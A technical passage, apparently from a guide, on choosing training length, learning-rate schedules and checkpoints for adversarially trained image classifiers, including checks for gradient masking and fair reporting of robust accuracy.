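| 300 | 4% | 45% |

Choosing by attack success alone would select 300 steps, at which the model refuses nearly half of all harmless requests. One solution is to set a limit on needless refusals, say 10%, before looking at any results, and then choose the model with the lowest attack success rate among those that meet it. This rule selects 150 steps here. The same rule works for the learning rate.

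Adaptive attackers are a particular concern for language models, because people can keep changing their approach when the model refuses. Beyer and colleagues note that reliable testing still takes considerable manual work to tailor strong attacks to each model. The correlation of 0.94 is with six fixed attack methods and may be lower for attackers who adapt. A developer who selects checkpoints with a fixed set of attacks should keep at least one method out of that set, and ask people who had no part in the training to attack the chosen model.

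## Pilot runs, substitute data and schedules fixed in advance

A developer can also fix the learning rate and the number of epochs before the final run, then train on every labelled example. The developer has to base these settings on an earlier run that held out examples, on another dataset, on runs that use less compute, or on substitute images.

### A pilot run with held-out images

Zhang and colleagues describe the common procedure for ordinary training:

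1. Divide the labelled examples into a training set and a hold-out set.
2. Train on the training set, find the best stopping point with the hold-out set and write down the epoch.
3. Train a new model on all the examples for the same number of epochs.

For adversarial training, the developer has to use robust accuracy as the score in the second step, and can also compare several learning rates in that step. Zhang and colleagues warn that the best stopping point on the full dataset may differ from the one found in the pilot.

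The full dataset has more updates per epoch than the pilot's smaller training set, so a developer can't keep both the number of epochs and the number of updates the same. Suppose the pilot holds out 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and uses batches of 128. It lowers the learning rate at epoch 100 and reaches its best held-out robust accuracy at epoch 105.

| | Pilot | Retraining, equal epochs | Retraining, equal updates |
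|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 40,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Updates per epoch | 313 | 391 | 391 |
| Drop in the learning rate | epoch 100 | epoch 100 | epoch 80 |
| End of training | epoch 105 | epoch 105 | epoch 84 |
| Total updates | 32,865 | 41,055 | 32,844 |
| Uses of each image | 105 | 105 | 84 |

Matching the pilot's number of updates lets the weights move about as far as they did in the pilot, while matching its number of epochs gives the model the same number of chances to fit each image. The number of epochs probably matters more for robust overfitting. Gowal and colleagues' best runs with and without extra data used each image the same number of times but took different numbers of updates. This is only weak evidence, because their batch sizes also differed.

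Whichever number of epochs the developer keeps, the drop in the learning rate has to move with the stopping point. If training ends at epoch 84 but the drop is still scheduled for epoch 100, the run will miss the drop and the sudden improvement that follows it.

The best stopping point may still differ between the pilot and the second run. A larger dataset takes longer to fit, so robust overfitting may start later. The second run also has different starting weights and a different order of images, and no held-out images remain to show whether it went on too long. Repeating the pilot with another random seed gives some idea of how much the best epoch varies by chance. An epoch in the middle of a broad peak is a safer choice than one with an isolated high score.

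With only 1,000 images held out, the two ways of counting give nearly the same training length, 105 and 103 epochs. But retraining would then take a second full run for a small gain, since each 1,000 training images added about 0.2 points of robust accuracy in the hold-out-size experiment on CIFAR-10. Retraining makes more sense on a dataset of 2,000 images, where a useful hold-out set takes up a large share of the data.

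Thoma (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, tested retraining without attacks. The pilot models held out 10% of the training images and stopped by accuracy on them. Thoma then trained new models on all the images, either for the pilots' average number of epochs or until the training loss stopped improving. These are the test accuracies, mostly for ensembles of ten models:

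| Dataset | Pilot models | Retrained for the same epochs | Retrained until the loss levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.86% | 88.88% | 91.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.03% | 69.08% | 71.01% |
| STL-10 (photographs, ten classes) | 78.66% | 78.64% | 83.25% |
| HASYv2 (handwritten symbols) | 85.92% | 85.05% | 82.89% |
| MNIST | 99.67% | 99.57% | 99.64% |

Retraining for the same number of epochs improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 but lowered it by about a point on CIFAR-10 and HASYv2, despite the extra images. The pilot runs stopped much too early on three of the datasets. On CIFAR-100 they averaged 155 epochs, while training until the loss levelled off took about 700 and gave better models. The last column is not a useful guide for adversarial training because of robust overfitting.

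### Cross-validation

A single split of a small dataset gives a noisy estimate of robust accuracy. With 500 labelled images and 100 of them held out, the standard error of a robust accuracy near 50% is 5 points. Five-fold cross-validation reduces this noise. The developer divides the images into five groups of 100, trains five models, each on four of the groups, and tests each model on the group it didn't train on. All 500 images then contribute to the score, and its standard error falls to roughly 2.2 points.

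The developer should average the five curves of robust accuracy and choose the epoch where the average is highest. Averaging the five best epochs can give a poor result. If the best epochs are 102, 104, 103, 151 and 105, their average is 113, although four of the five models did best by epoch 105.

The main drawback is the cost. With K folds, each run trains on (K − 1)/K of the images, so K runs take as long as K − 1 runs on the full dataset. Comparing S settings and then training the final model takes

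$$S(K-1)+1$$

full runs. Wang and colleagues report 131.6 seconds per epoch for adversarial training of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with one graphics card, which comes to 7.3 hours for 200 epochs. At that speed, comparing three learning rates with five folds and then training the final model would take 95 hours. A single split with a fifth of the images held out would take 25. Neither figure includes the attacks on held-out images.

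Cross-validation is therefore most practical on small datasets, where it also helps most. It doesn't remove the uncertainty about retraining on all the data, because each of the five models trains on only 80% of it.

### Borrowed schedules

A developer who can't run a pilot can copy a schedule from a similar dataset. The simplest rule to copy is to stop training soon after the learning rate first drops. Rice and colleagues found the lowest robust error on CIFAR-10 at that point. Wang and colleagues' best checkpoint for plain adversarial training came at about epoch 110, ten epochs after the drop. The rule doesn't always hold. Gowal and colleagues' best checkpoint came after the second drop, and Wang and colleagues' own method, which lowers the rate more gently, did best at around epoch 170.

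The right number of epochs can differ a lot even between similar datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number and size of images, and Thoma trained the same type of network on both with the same settings. The pilot runs stopped after an average of 84 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 155 on CIFAR-100. This was ordinary, not adversarial, training, but it is a reason not to expect the exact number of epochs to carry over from one dataset to another.

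Another option is a short cyclic schedule. It ends at a very low learning rate, and the last checkpoint may be as good as any earlier one. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, used such a schedule to train CIFAR-10 classifiers to resist corruptions such as blur, fog and snow. The learning rate rose to 0.2 at epoch 40, then fell until epoch 100. They were ready to stop early if held-out accuracy fell, but the last checkpoint was the best for every training method.

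Wong and Kolter tuned this schedule on validation data for a baseline that used data augmentation instead of attacks, then reused it unchanged for adversarial training on the same images. The schedule transferred, but their attacks searched through corruptions produced by a generator, so it may not transfer to training against small changes to each pixel. In Rice and colleagues' experiments with such changes, a cyclic schedule that was too long still made the final model worse.

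Other settings don't always carry over between datasets either. Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, varied the share of attacked images in each batch and the limit ε of the training attack. On MNIST, the best of 50 combinations in a grid search was a share of 86% and an ε of 0.49. On SVHN, the best setting was a share of 48% and an ε of 0.049.

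In both cases, the best training limit was about 1.6 times the limit used for testing, so that ratio would have carried over between the datasets, but the share of attacked images would not. With their SVHN network, robustness dropped sharply when every image was attacked and ε was high, although other researchers had trained a wider network successfully that way. A borrowed setting should therefore come from a similar network as well as similar data. Duesterwald and colleagues chose their settings on 12,000 held-out images and didn't compare training lengths or learning rates.

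### Cheaper proxy runs

A developer who can hold out images for a pilot but lacks the compute for many full runs can narrow down the settings with runs that need less compute. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, tested this on networks for ImageNet, SVHN and CIFAR-10. They measured 19,208 configurations, which took about 50,000 GPU hours. Many of the runs began with ordinary training and then switched to adversarial training.

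The paper first examines whether the adversarial phase needs its own learning rate, momentum and batch size. Compared with the best shared settings, the best separate settings lowered the error on unattacked images by 9% on average and robust error by 5%. These are relative reductions, so 5% would take a robust error of 50% down to 47.5%. The paper's headline reductions of up to 80% and 43% are the most favourable cases, and they include runs whose ordinary phase had poor settings.

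In the ten cases where separate settings helped most, the better models used lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase. Mendes and colleagues suggest that a model that already classifies ordinary images well needs only small adjustments. They tried only two learning rates, 0.1 and 0.01, so the result favours 0.01 over 0.1 but doesn't show whether an even lower rate would be better.

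They then checked whether training with a weaker attack predicts which settings work best with 20-step PGD:

| Training attack | ImageNet | SVHN and CIFAR-10 | Median time saved on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | above 95% | 53% to above 90% | 54% |
| Five-step PGD | above 95% | above 80%, usually above 90% | 42% |
| Ten-step PGD | above 95% | above 80%, usually above 90% | 28% |

The middle columns show the correlation with the errors after 20-step training. FGSM was least reliable on SVHN with the larger perturbation limit, and catastrophic overfitting is a likely cause. Five-step PGD looks like a reasonable compromise.

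Suppose a developer wants to compare eight settings. Training takes 21 gradient computations per image per epoch with 20-step PGD and six with five-step PGD. Training all eight settings with 20 steps would take 168 computations per image per epoch. Training all eight with five steps and then repeating the best two with 20 steps would take 90, or 46% fewer. The developer should still use the same strong attack to score every model on the held-out images.

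Mendes and colleagues automated this kind of search with taKG, a method that uses earlier results to choose which setting to try next and how much computation to use on it. Letting it vary the number of attack steps as well as the number of epochs made the search 2.1 times as fast on SVHN and 1.28 times as fast on ImageNet, and shortened it from 32 hours to 22 on CIFAR-10. Varying only the attack steps worked less well than varying only the epochs.

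None of the runs lasted more than 16 epochs, so the results provide little evidence about robust overfitting, which on CIFAR-10 usually appears much later. Short proxy runs may also favour a learning rate that improves robustness quickly at first but does worse in a long run. The search still needs to measure robust accuracy for every configuration. If it is measured on training images, a faster search will only find the settings that fit those images best.

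### Substitute hold-out images

Altered copies of the training images are the easiest substitute for a hold-out set, but a poor one. A photograph of a dog with added fog still shows the same dog, which the model has already learned to classify. When Wong and Kolter set aside 2% of the CIFAR-10 images for validation, they also set aside every corrupted version of those images. Any developer who uses altered copies should do the same, because otherwise the hold-out set will contain pictures the model has effectively trained on.

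New, unlabelled photographs from the same source are more promising. An ordinary classifier can label them before the attack, so it doesn't have to be robust. Let e be the share of wrong labels, R the model's robust accuracy on the correctly labelled images, and s how often the attacked model gives the same wrong answer as the labels on the others. The measured robust accuracy is

$$R_{\text{measured}}=(1-e)R+es$$

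Take the invented checkpoints A and B again, with robust accuracies of 52% and 45% on new images, and suppose that s is 5% for both. Thoma's best ensembles had error rates of about 8% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on CIFAR-100, which gives plausible values for e:

| Share of wrong labels | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.0% | 45.0% | 7.0 points |
| 8% | 48.2% | 41.8% | 6.4 points |
| 29% | 38.4% | 33.4% | 5.0 points |

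The wrong labels lower both scores and shrink A's lead but don't change the order. To reverse the order with 8% wrong labels, B's predictions would have to match the wrong labels about 80 percentage points more often than A's do. With 29% wrong labels, 17 points would be enough. That could happen if the labelling classifier and B had learned the same mistakes from the same training images. Keeping only the photographs that the classifier labels with high confidence reduces the number of wrong labels, but the remaining images are easier, and the ranking on them may be different.

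Generated images carry a further risk when the generator learned from the same examples as the classifier. Some of its images may be close copies of training images, and the model's robust accuracy on those will be close to R_train. Suppose a share m of the generated images are near-copies and the rest behave like new images. With the earlier figures for R_train, 60% for A and 85% for B, the scores are

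$$A:\;52+8m\qquad\qquad B:\;45+40m$$

B scores higher than A once m, the share of near-copies among the images, exceeds 7/32, or about 22%. If 30% of the images are near-copies, A scores 54.4% and B 57.0%, so the developer picks the worse model. Generating more images makes the scores less noisy but doesn't correct this error.

Comparing each generated image with its closest training images can reveal obvious copies but may miss subtler overlap, such as a training object on a new background. Training the generator on separate labelled images avoids the overlap, but those images could serve directly as a hold-out set. Training it on a large public collection also avoids the overlap, though the generated images may differ from the images the classifier will be used on.

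A developer can test substitute validation data on a similar dataset with plenty of labels by checking whether it leads to choosing nearly the same checkpoint as real held-out images. The test should repeat the whole procedure, including training the generator on the same examples as the classifier if that is the plan.

### Averaging the weights

The stopping point matters less if robust accuracy stays close to its peak until the end of training. One way to achieve this is to average the weights over the run. After each update, the developer moves a separate set of averaged weights φ slightly towards the current weights θ:

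$$\phi\leftarrow\gamma\phi+(1-\gamma)\theta$$

Wang and colleagues used γ = 0.999. If an averaged weight is 0.500 and the current weight is 0.700, the new average is 0.999 × 0.500 + 0.001 × 0.700 = 0.5002. If the current weight stayed at 0.700, the average would reach 0.565 after one CIFAR-10 epoch of 391 updates and 0.696 after ten epochs.

This average smooths out the jitter between updates, but it depends almost entirely on the last few epochs. Fifty epochs into robust overfitting, the good weights from just after the drop in the learning rate contribute practically nothing. Averaging alone therefore raised the peak in Wang and colleagues' experiments but didn't prevent the decline. These are their results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack:

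| Training method | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.51% | 42.31% | 5.20 points |
| Weight averaging | 49.89% | 43.83% | 6.06 points |
| Weight averaging and distillation | 49.82% | 49.37% | 0.45 points |
| Weight averaging and CutMix | 49.67% | 49.59% | 0.08 points |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 50.09% | 49.85% | 0.24 points |

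Distillation trains the model to match the outputs of models trained earlier, and CutMix pastes a patch of one training image into another. Both reduced the loss of robustness far more than averaging alone. CutMix was less effective on a larger network, where the last checkpoint was 1.51 points below the best.

A smaller drop in the learning rate also helped. Wang and colleagues varied the factor by which the rate falls while averaging the weights:

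| Rate divided by | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Last checkpoint, unattacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.89% | 43.83% | 84.94% |
| 4 | 50.38% | 46.95% | 85.38% |
| 1.5 | 50.81% | 50.58% | 82.39% |
| 1.3 | 50.80% | 50.75% | 81.27% |

When each drop divided the learning rate by 1.5 instead of 10, the last checkpoint was more robust than the best checkpoint from the run with tenfold drops, but its accuracy on unattacked images was 2.55 points lower than at the end of that run. The smaller factor is attractive without a hold-out set because it needs no stopping rule. Spreading the usual tenfold drops over many epochs was much less effective, and robust accuracy at the last checkpoint still fell below 45%.

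Hu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *MEAT*, replace the average with a median. Suppose one weight had the values 0.50, 0.52, 0.51, 0.53 and 0.95 at five points in the run. Its mean is 0.602, but its median is 0.52, so the outlier has little effect. They take the median separately for every weight, starting halfway through a 120-epoch run. These are results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD:

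| Training method | Best | Last | Loss | Best with median | Last with median | Loss with median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.48% | 53.19% | 2.29 points | 59.24% | 59.11% | 0.13 points |
| MART | 56.24% | 51.78% | 4.46 points | 58.75% | 55.78% | 2.97 points |
| Plain adversarial training | 48.93% | 44.42% | 4.51 points | 60.08% | 58.89% | 1.19 points |

The best result was with TRADES, where the loss was 0.13 points. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-100, the median still lost 3.22 points under AutoAttack. A median can remove a few unusual values, but not a drift that affects most of the saved weights.

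The gain over plain adversarial training is also probably smaller than it looks. Hu and colleagues' plain model reached 48.93%, but Wang and colleagues reported 56.62% for the same type of network under the same number of attack steps.

Stochastic weight averaging, which averages weights saved during training, doesn't help on every dataset. In *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory*, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 to 48.61%, from 47.43% with early stopping. On SVHN, it gave 40.24%, more than 5 points below the 45.72% from early stopping.

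### Weight perturbation and extra data

Adversarial weight perturbation limits robust overfitting during training. For each batch, it attacks the images and then finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss further. It then updates the original weights using the gradient computed at the changed weights. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this made each epoch take about 9% longer.

The last checkpoint was also close to the best on other datasets, with accuracy under AutoAttack only 0.15 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 0.05 points lower on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class reduced version of ImageNet. Wang and colleagues used the settings from the method's original paper without retuning them, so this is some evidence that the settings can be reused.

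Extra training data can delay robust overfitting or prevent it within the planned run. With 20 million generated images, for example, the best model came at the end of training. But the last checkpoint isn't always a safe choice. Rice and colleagues added images without human labels and found that robust accuracy could vary widely between epochs even after training had converged. Some checkpoints were better than the best one trained without the extra images, but finding them required testing on held-out images.

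### How researchers tuned these methods

A method that needs no stopping point may still have settings chosen with held-out images. The reweighting method WOT, for example, fits its factors to held-out images.

Wang and colleagues selected their best checkpoints on 1,000 held-out images for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for Tiny ImageNet. They don't state which images they used to choose how much to lower the learning rate, and they compare values by test accuracy. For the version of their method that leaves out the stronger attack, they divided the rate by 1.5 for the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, by 1.3 for a larger network and by 4 on Tiny ImageNet. A developer with a new dataset would have to guess this factor, although the CIFAR-10 results suggest that any small factor is safer than 10.

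Hu and colleagues don't mention a validation set, so they may have picked their best checkpoints on the test images. That would slightly inflate the accuracy of the best checkpoints, and therefore the fall in accuracy from best to last, but it wouldn't affect the figures for the last checkpoints. When to start averaging is also a choice. Wang and colleagues started at epoch 105 because robust overfitting often begins soon after the first learning rate drop, as they knew from earlier experiments that measured robust accuracy on images outside the training set.

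## Measuring and reporting the result

To find out whether a stopping rule worked, a developer has to attack the finished model on images not used in training. Mistakes in this test can make a poor rule look good. They also make published results less reliable for anyone who borrows a schedule from them.

### Choosing the checkpoint on the test set

Choosing a checkpoint by its score on the test images uses them as a validation set, which leaves no unused images to measure how much of that score is due to luck.

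The published robust error for TRADES on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%. Rice and colleagues found that this result relied heavily on an early checkpoint chosen by its performance on the test set. When they trained TRADES for longer, robust error rose from a low of 44.1% to 50.6%.

Most of this 6.5-point difference probably reflects a real gap between an earlier model and a later, overfitted one, rather than luck. Rice and colleagues found that the checkpoint chosen on held-out images was almost as good as the best one on the test set, and that the held-out error curve closely followed the test curve. They concluded that picking the best checkpoint doesn't seem to overfit the test set significantly. However, this evidence covers only the choice among checkpoints of a single run, not a learning rate or loss tuned on the test images.

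For a developer without a hold-out set, the real difference between checkpoints matters more than the luck in selecting one. The published 43.4% for TRADES depends on a choice of checkpoint that this developer can't make. Training to the end on similar data would give a result closer to 50.6%.

The remedy is to choose settings on one set of images and report results on another. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026), a paper on attacks that change only a few pixels, chose every setting on images kept out of the evaluation and disclosed that three of the settings came from a comparison of nine variants. A developer who can't spare any images for choosing can fix the stopping point before the run and report that checkpoint, whatever its score.

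### Comparing a best checkpoint with a last one

If a researcher compares a new method's best checkpoint with an older method's last one, the older method's robust overfitting looks like progress by the new method. Rice and colleagues' figures for robust error on CIFAR-10 show how large this effect can be:

| Method | Best test checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
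| TRADES | 44.1% | 50.6% |

The measured gap between TRADES and plain adversarial training depends on which checkpoints are compared. TRADES has a robust error 0.9 points higher when both methods use their best checkpoint, and 0.8 points lower when both use their final one. Comparing the best TRADES checkpoint with the final model from plain adversarial training inflates the advantage of TRADES to 7.3 points. Rice and colleagues also ran a closer comparison, using the same network and 20-step attack as the TRADES paper. Plain adversarial training with early stopping had a robust error of 42.3%, compared with the published 43.4% for TRADES. They argue that early stopping alone can match the gains of virtually all the newer algorithms of that time.

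Researchers could easily compare methods that stopped training early with methods that did not. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, by Pang, Yang and colleagues, lists the CIFAR-10 settings of 21 methods, and only TRADES and Rice and colleagues' method stopped early. A few of the others did not lower the learning rate until shortly before the end (epoch 100 of 110 in one case), which has much the same effect.

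Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting both the best and the last result for every method and selecting the best checkpoint the same way each time. The last result should be an average over several epochs, because a single checkpoint can be unusually good or bad. Rice and colleagues averaged over five epochs. When they trained with extra images that had no human labels, robust error over those epochs averaged 47.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points.

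Developers who won't have a hold-out set should compare methods by their results at the final checkpoint, since that is usually the one they will get.

### Attacks that are too weak

A weak attack can put models in the wrong order, as in Stutz and colleagues' comparison of training methods. Pang and colleagues give another example, with a kind of adversarial training that cuts the training attack short. These are results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using one of the three versions they tried:

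| Training attack | Unattacked images | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full length | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Cut short | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |

Someone who tested only with ten-step PGD would see accuracy on unattacked images rise by 4 points with almost no loss of robustness, but accuracy under AutoAttack falls by 2.5 points.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give several ways to check that an attack is strong enough:

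- **Double the number of steps.** If the longer attack breaks more images, the shorter one had not finished. With changes of up to 8/255, attacks that use gradients generally need somewhere under 100 or 1,000 steps.
- **Start from several random points.** Earlier work found at least ten to be effective.
- **Use an attack that training didn't use.** A model can adapt to the particular attack it trained against, and testing with the same one then overstates its robustness.
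- **Combine attacks image by image.** AutoAttack already does this.

They also ask researchers to report every setting of the attack and how they chose it.

### Signs of gradient masking

More steps don't help if the model's gradients point the attack in useless directions. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes behaviour that suggests this problem, and researchers have turned the list into a standard set of five tests. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) gives the results of all five for one model, which showed none of the warning signs:

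| Warning sign | What it suggests | Accuracy of the example model |
|---|---|---|
| One step breaks more images than many steps | The longer attack gets stuck | 76.31% after one step, 43.65% after 20 |
| A black-box attack breaks more images than one with full access | The model's gradients mislead the attack | 59.17% on images altered to fool another model, 43.65% with full access |
| An attack without limits fails on some images | The attack is not working, since it could replace the whole picture | 0% |
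| Random changes succeed where the gradient attack failed | The gradient attack misses harmful changes within reach | No successes in 100 random tries per image |
| A higher limit breaks no more images | The attack can't use the extra room | 43.65%, 10.70%, 0.49% and 0% at 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 |

Every test but the third compares an attack with one that has less freedom or less information. For instance, every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so a working attack can't do worse at the higher limit. Carlini and colleagues add a check with a known answer. If each pixel can change by half its full range, an attacker can turn any picture solid grey, and no model can then do better than guessing. If a ten-class model still has 30% accuracy at that limit, the attack has failed.

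The example model's result on random changes is the weakest evidence of the five, because 100 tries cover very little of the space around an image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* suggests 100,000 or more.

Xiao and colleagues' model, which had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, shows the second warning sign. In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) noticed that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered this model's accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished. Restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered it further, to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

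A defence can pass all five tests without being robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes one such defence, Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside the network. An attack that averages the gradient over many random draws still breaks it. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) found a different problem in four other defences. An attack's loss can have several terms, and if the gradient of one term is much larger than the rest, the attack follows it in a poor direction. These defences looked more robust than they were, and the tests didn't detect the problem.

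Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on their own, longer checklist for the same reason. There are probably completely ineffective defences that would pass every item, and some of the strongest known defences don't satisfy all of them. They consider an attack designed for the specific model the most important part of any evaluation. Such an attack matters most when the training method is unusual. For checkpoints from ordinary adversarial training, the five tests and AutoAttack are a reasonable minimum.

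A developer without held-out images can run the five tests on training images, but the tests, like other attacks on those images, can't reveal robust overfitting.

### Training settings that differ between methods

A new method may score higher only because its other training settings are better, even when the attack is strong and the checkpoints are chosen fairly. The 21 methods that Pang and colleagues listed used between 30 and 300 epochs, batches of 32 to 256 images, and weight decays of 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005.

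Pang and colleagues noticed that TRADES and Rice and colleagues' version of plain adversarial training differed in three details that papers rarely discuss:

| Setting | TRADES | Rice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| Batch normalization during the attack | evaluation mode (stored averages) | training mode (statistics of the current minibatch) |
| Starting point of the attack | random, from a bell curve | random, uniform over the allowed changes |

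The two sets of details can change robust accuracy by about 5 points, as much as many papers have claimed for a new method. Most of the effect seems to come from weight decay. These are results for a wide residual network with plain adversarial training:

| Weight decay | Batch normalization | Unattacked images | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | training mode | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
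| 0.0002 | training mode | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | training mode | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| 0.0005 | evaluation mode | 87.38% | 56.04% | 51.93% |

Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 added 5.8 points of accuracy under AutoAttack but only 0.2 points on unattacked images, so a developer who tuned it by ordinary accuracy would hardly notice a difference. The batch normalization mode changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points on any of six networks.

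Weight decay also affects how long to train. With a lower value, the model learned faster at first but began to overfit sooner, so an epoch count taken from a paper may be too high at a lower weight decay. When Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate earlier, before overfitting set in, a weight decay of 0.0005 still gave the most robust model, so training too long doesn't fully explain why the lower values did worse.

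The best learning rate also depends on the batch size. With batches of 512 images instead of 128, the wide network had 50.17% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at the usual learning rate of 0.1. Raising the rate in proportion, to 0.4, gave 55.49%. Someone who copies a learning rate but changes the batch size to suit a different graphics card could lose about 5 points of robust accuracy.

### Unequal tuning

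The same sensitivity makes it easy to beat an untuned baseline. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with a weight decay of 0.0005 instead of 0.0002, its accuracy under AutoAttack on one network rose from 50.59% to 54.39%. This beat the best models then on the AutoAttack leaderboard. A new method tested at 0.0005 against the original TRADES could therefore have appeared almost 4 points better even if the method itself had no effect.

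A difference in weight decay could also explain much of the gap between Hu and colleagues' weak plain model and Wang and colleagues' model of the same type.

A paper should state how many settings the researchers tried for each method, including runs they discarded, and which images they used to compare them. Trying 50 settings for a new method and one for the baseline favours the new method even if both are equally good, because the highest of many scores is partly luck. Pang and colleagues recommend either tuning the settings on validation images or following a setup with a long record of use. A developer without validation images can only follow an established setup, and should copy all of it, including the weight decay and batch size.

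### Random seeds and small test samples

The random seed determines a model's starting weights, the order of its training images and the starting points of the attacks. Gowal and colleagues saw a standard deviation of about 0.25 points between repeated runs. With that much variation, two equally good methods will differ by at least 0.5 points about one time in six if each gets a single run, and about one time in 70 if each score is the average of three runs. Reporting only the best of five runs adds about 0.3 points to the score of a typical run.

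In *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory*, the choice of hold-out set made little difference on CIFAR-10 and changed robust accuracy by at most 0.26 points on CIFAR-100.

More seeds don't make up for a small number of test images, because the sampling error depends mainly on the number of different images. If three models are tested on the same 1,000 images, the 3,000 answers are not independent, because all three models are likely to misclassify an unusually hard image. *CÆNL* (2026), a study of how to choose images for labelling, gives this warning about its own experiments, in which models trained with six seeds were tested on the same 5,000 images.

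Researchers often attack only a sample of the test set when the attack takes a long time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which uses a generative model to clean up images before classifying them, used 512 random test images in its experiments. The researchers checked the sample by attacking published models on it and comparing the results with the figures for the full test set. Most results differed by less than 1.5 points, and the models ranked in the same order, but one ImageNet model had a robust accuracy of 31.06% on the sample and 29.22% on the full set.

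That difference is unremarkable because the standard error for 512 images is about 2 points at this accuracy. But if a new model had scored 30.5% on the sample, comparing it with the published 29.22% would have made it look better than the older model, even though the older model scored higher on the same 512 images. Testing every model on one fixed sample avoided this mistake.

### What RobustBench requires

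RobustBench protects readers from most errors in the attack, but not from errors in choosing the checkpoint. Croce and colleagues accept a model only if it meets these conditions:

- Its gradients are not zero in general.
- It gives the same answer every time for the same image.
- It doesn't solve an optimization problem while classifying an image.
- A public paper describes how it works.
- The submitters share the checkpoint with the maintainers, though they may keep it private.

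The first three conditions exclude models that often make gradient attacks fail without being much more robust. The maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves. They may temporarily list a model without its checkpoint, but they mark its result as unverified and may remove it later. They also welcome results from stronger attacks. The RobustBench site gives the best known robust accuracy for each model.

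The submission instructions, in a copy from May 2026, keep the three restrictions on models. Croce and colleagues include an example of the record for each entry. Its twelve fields cover the paper's link, title, authors and venue, the dataset, the network, the perturbation limit, any extra training data, the number of forward passes, and three accuracy figures (on unattacked images, under AutoAttack and as originally reported). No field records how the submitters chose the checkpoint, how many settings they tried or how many seeds they used, so readers have to look for this in the paper.

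The CIFAR-10 ranking uses the public test images, so if a submitter chose a checkpoint on those images, the model's ranked score would include selection bias. This bias probably has little effect on the broad order. Croce and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on other datasets, including a newly gathered one made to resemble CIFAR-10, and found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher robust accuracy on those datasets too.

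Small gaps in robust accuracy are less reliable. In the ranking, Rice and colleagues' model has 53.42% robust accuracy and the next one has 53.34%, a difference of eight images in 10,000, which is well within the usual variation between seeds.

### A reporting table

Suppose a developer has 2,000 labelled photographs of ten kinds of machine part and trains on all of them. After training, the developer takes and labels 1,000 new photographs and uses them only to test the finished models. Without new photographs, the developer would have to report robust accuracy as "not measured".

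The developer can also attack earlier checkpoints on the new photographs to find out how much a hold-out set would have helped. The developer must record the main result first and can't replace it with the best checkpoint's score. If the developer changes the schedule in response, those photographs become a hold-out set, and the next model must be tested on new ones.

All the figures in this table are invented:

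| What to report | Entry for this run |
|---|---|
| Model and threat model | ResNet-18; each pixel may change by up to 8/255 |
| Data used for selection | None of the developer's own; the schedule comes from published CIFAR-10 experiments that did use held-out images |
| Rule fixed before the run | 200 epochs; learning rate 0.1, divided by 1.5 at epochs 100 and 150; weight decay 0.0005; batches of 128; averaged weights; keep the last checkpoint; no other settings tried |
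| Selection attack | None; ten-step PGD on 128 training images after each epoch, only to detect a collapse |
| Final attack | AutoAttack on all 1,000 new photographs, with no warning of gradient masking |
| Last checkpoint | 43.1% robust accuracy, 78.4% on unattacked photographs (averages of three runs) |
| Best checkpoint, found afterwards | 44.3% under AutoAttack at epoch 140 (average of three runs); not used for any decision |
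| Seeds and uncertainty | Three runs with 42.6%, 43.0% and 43.7%; standard error of about 1.6 points, mostly from the limited number of photographs |
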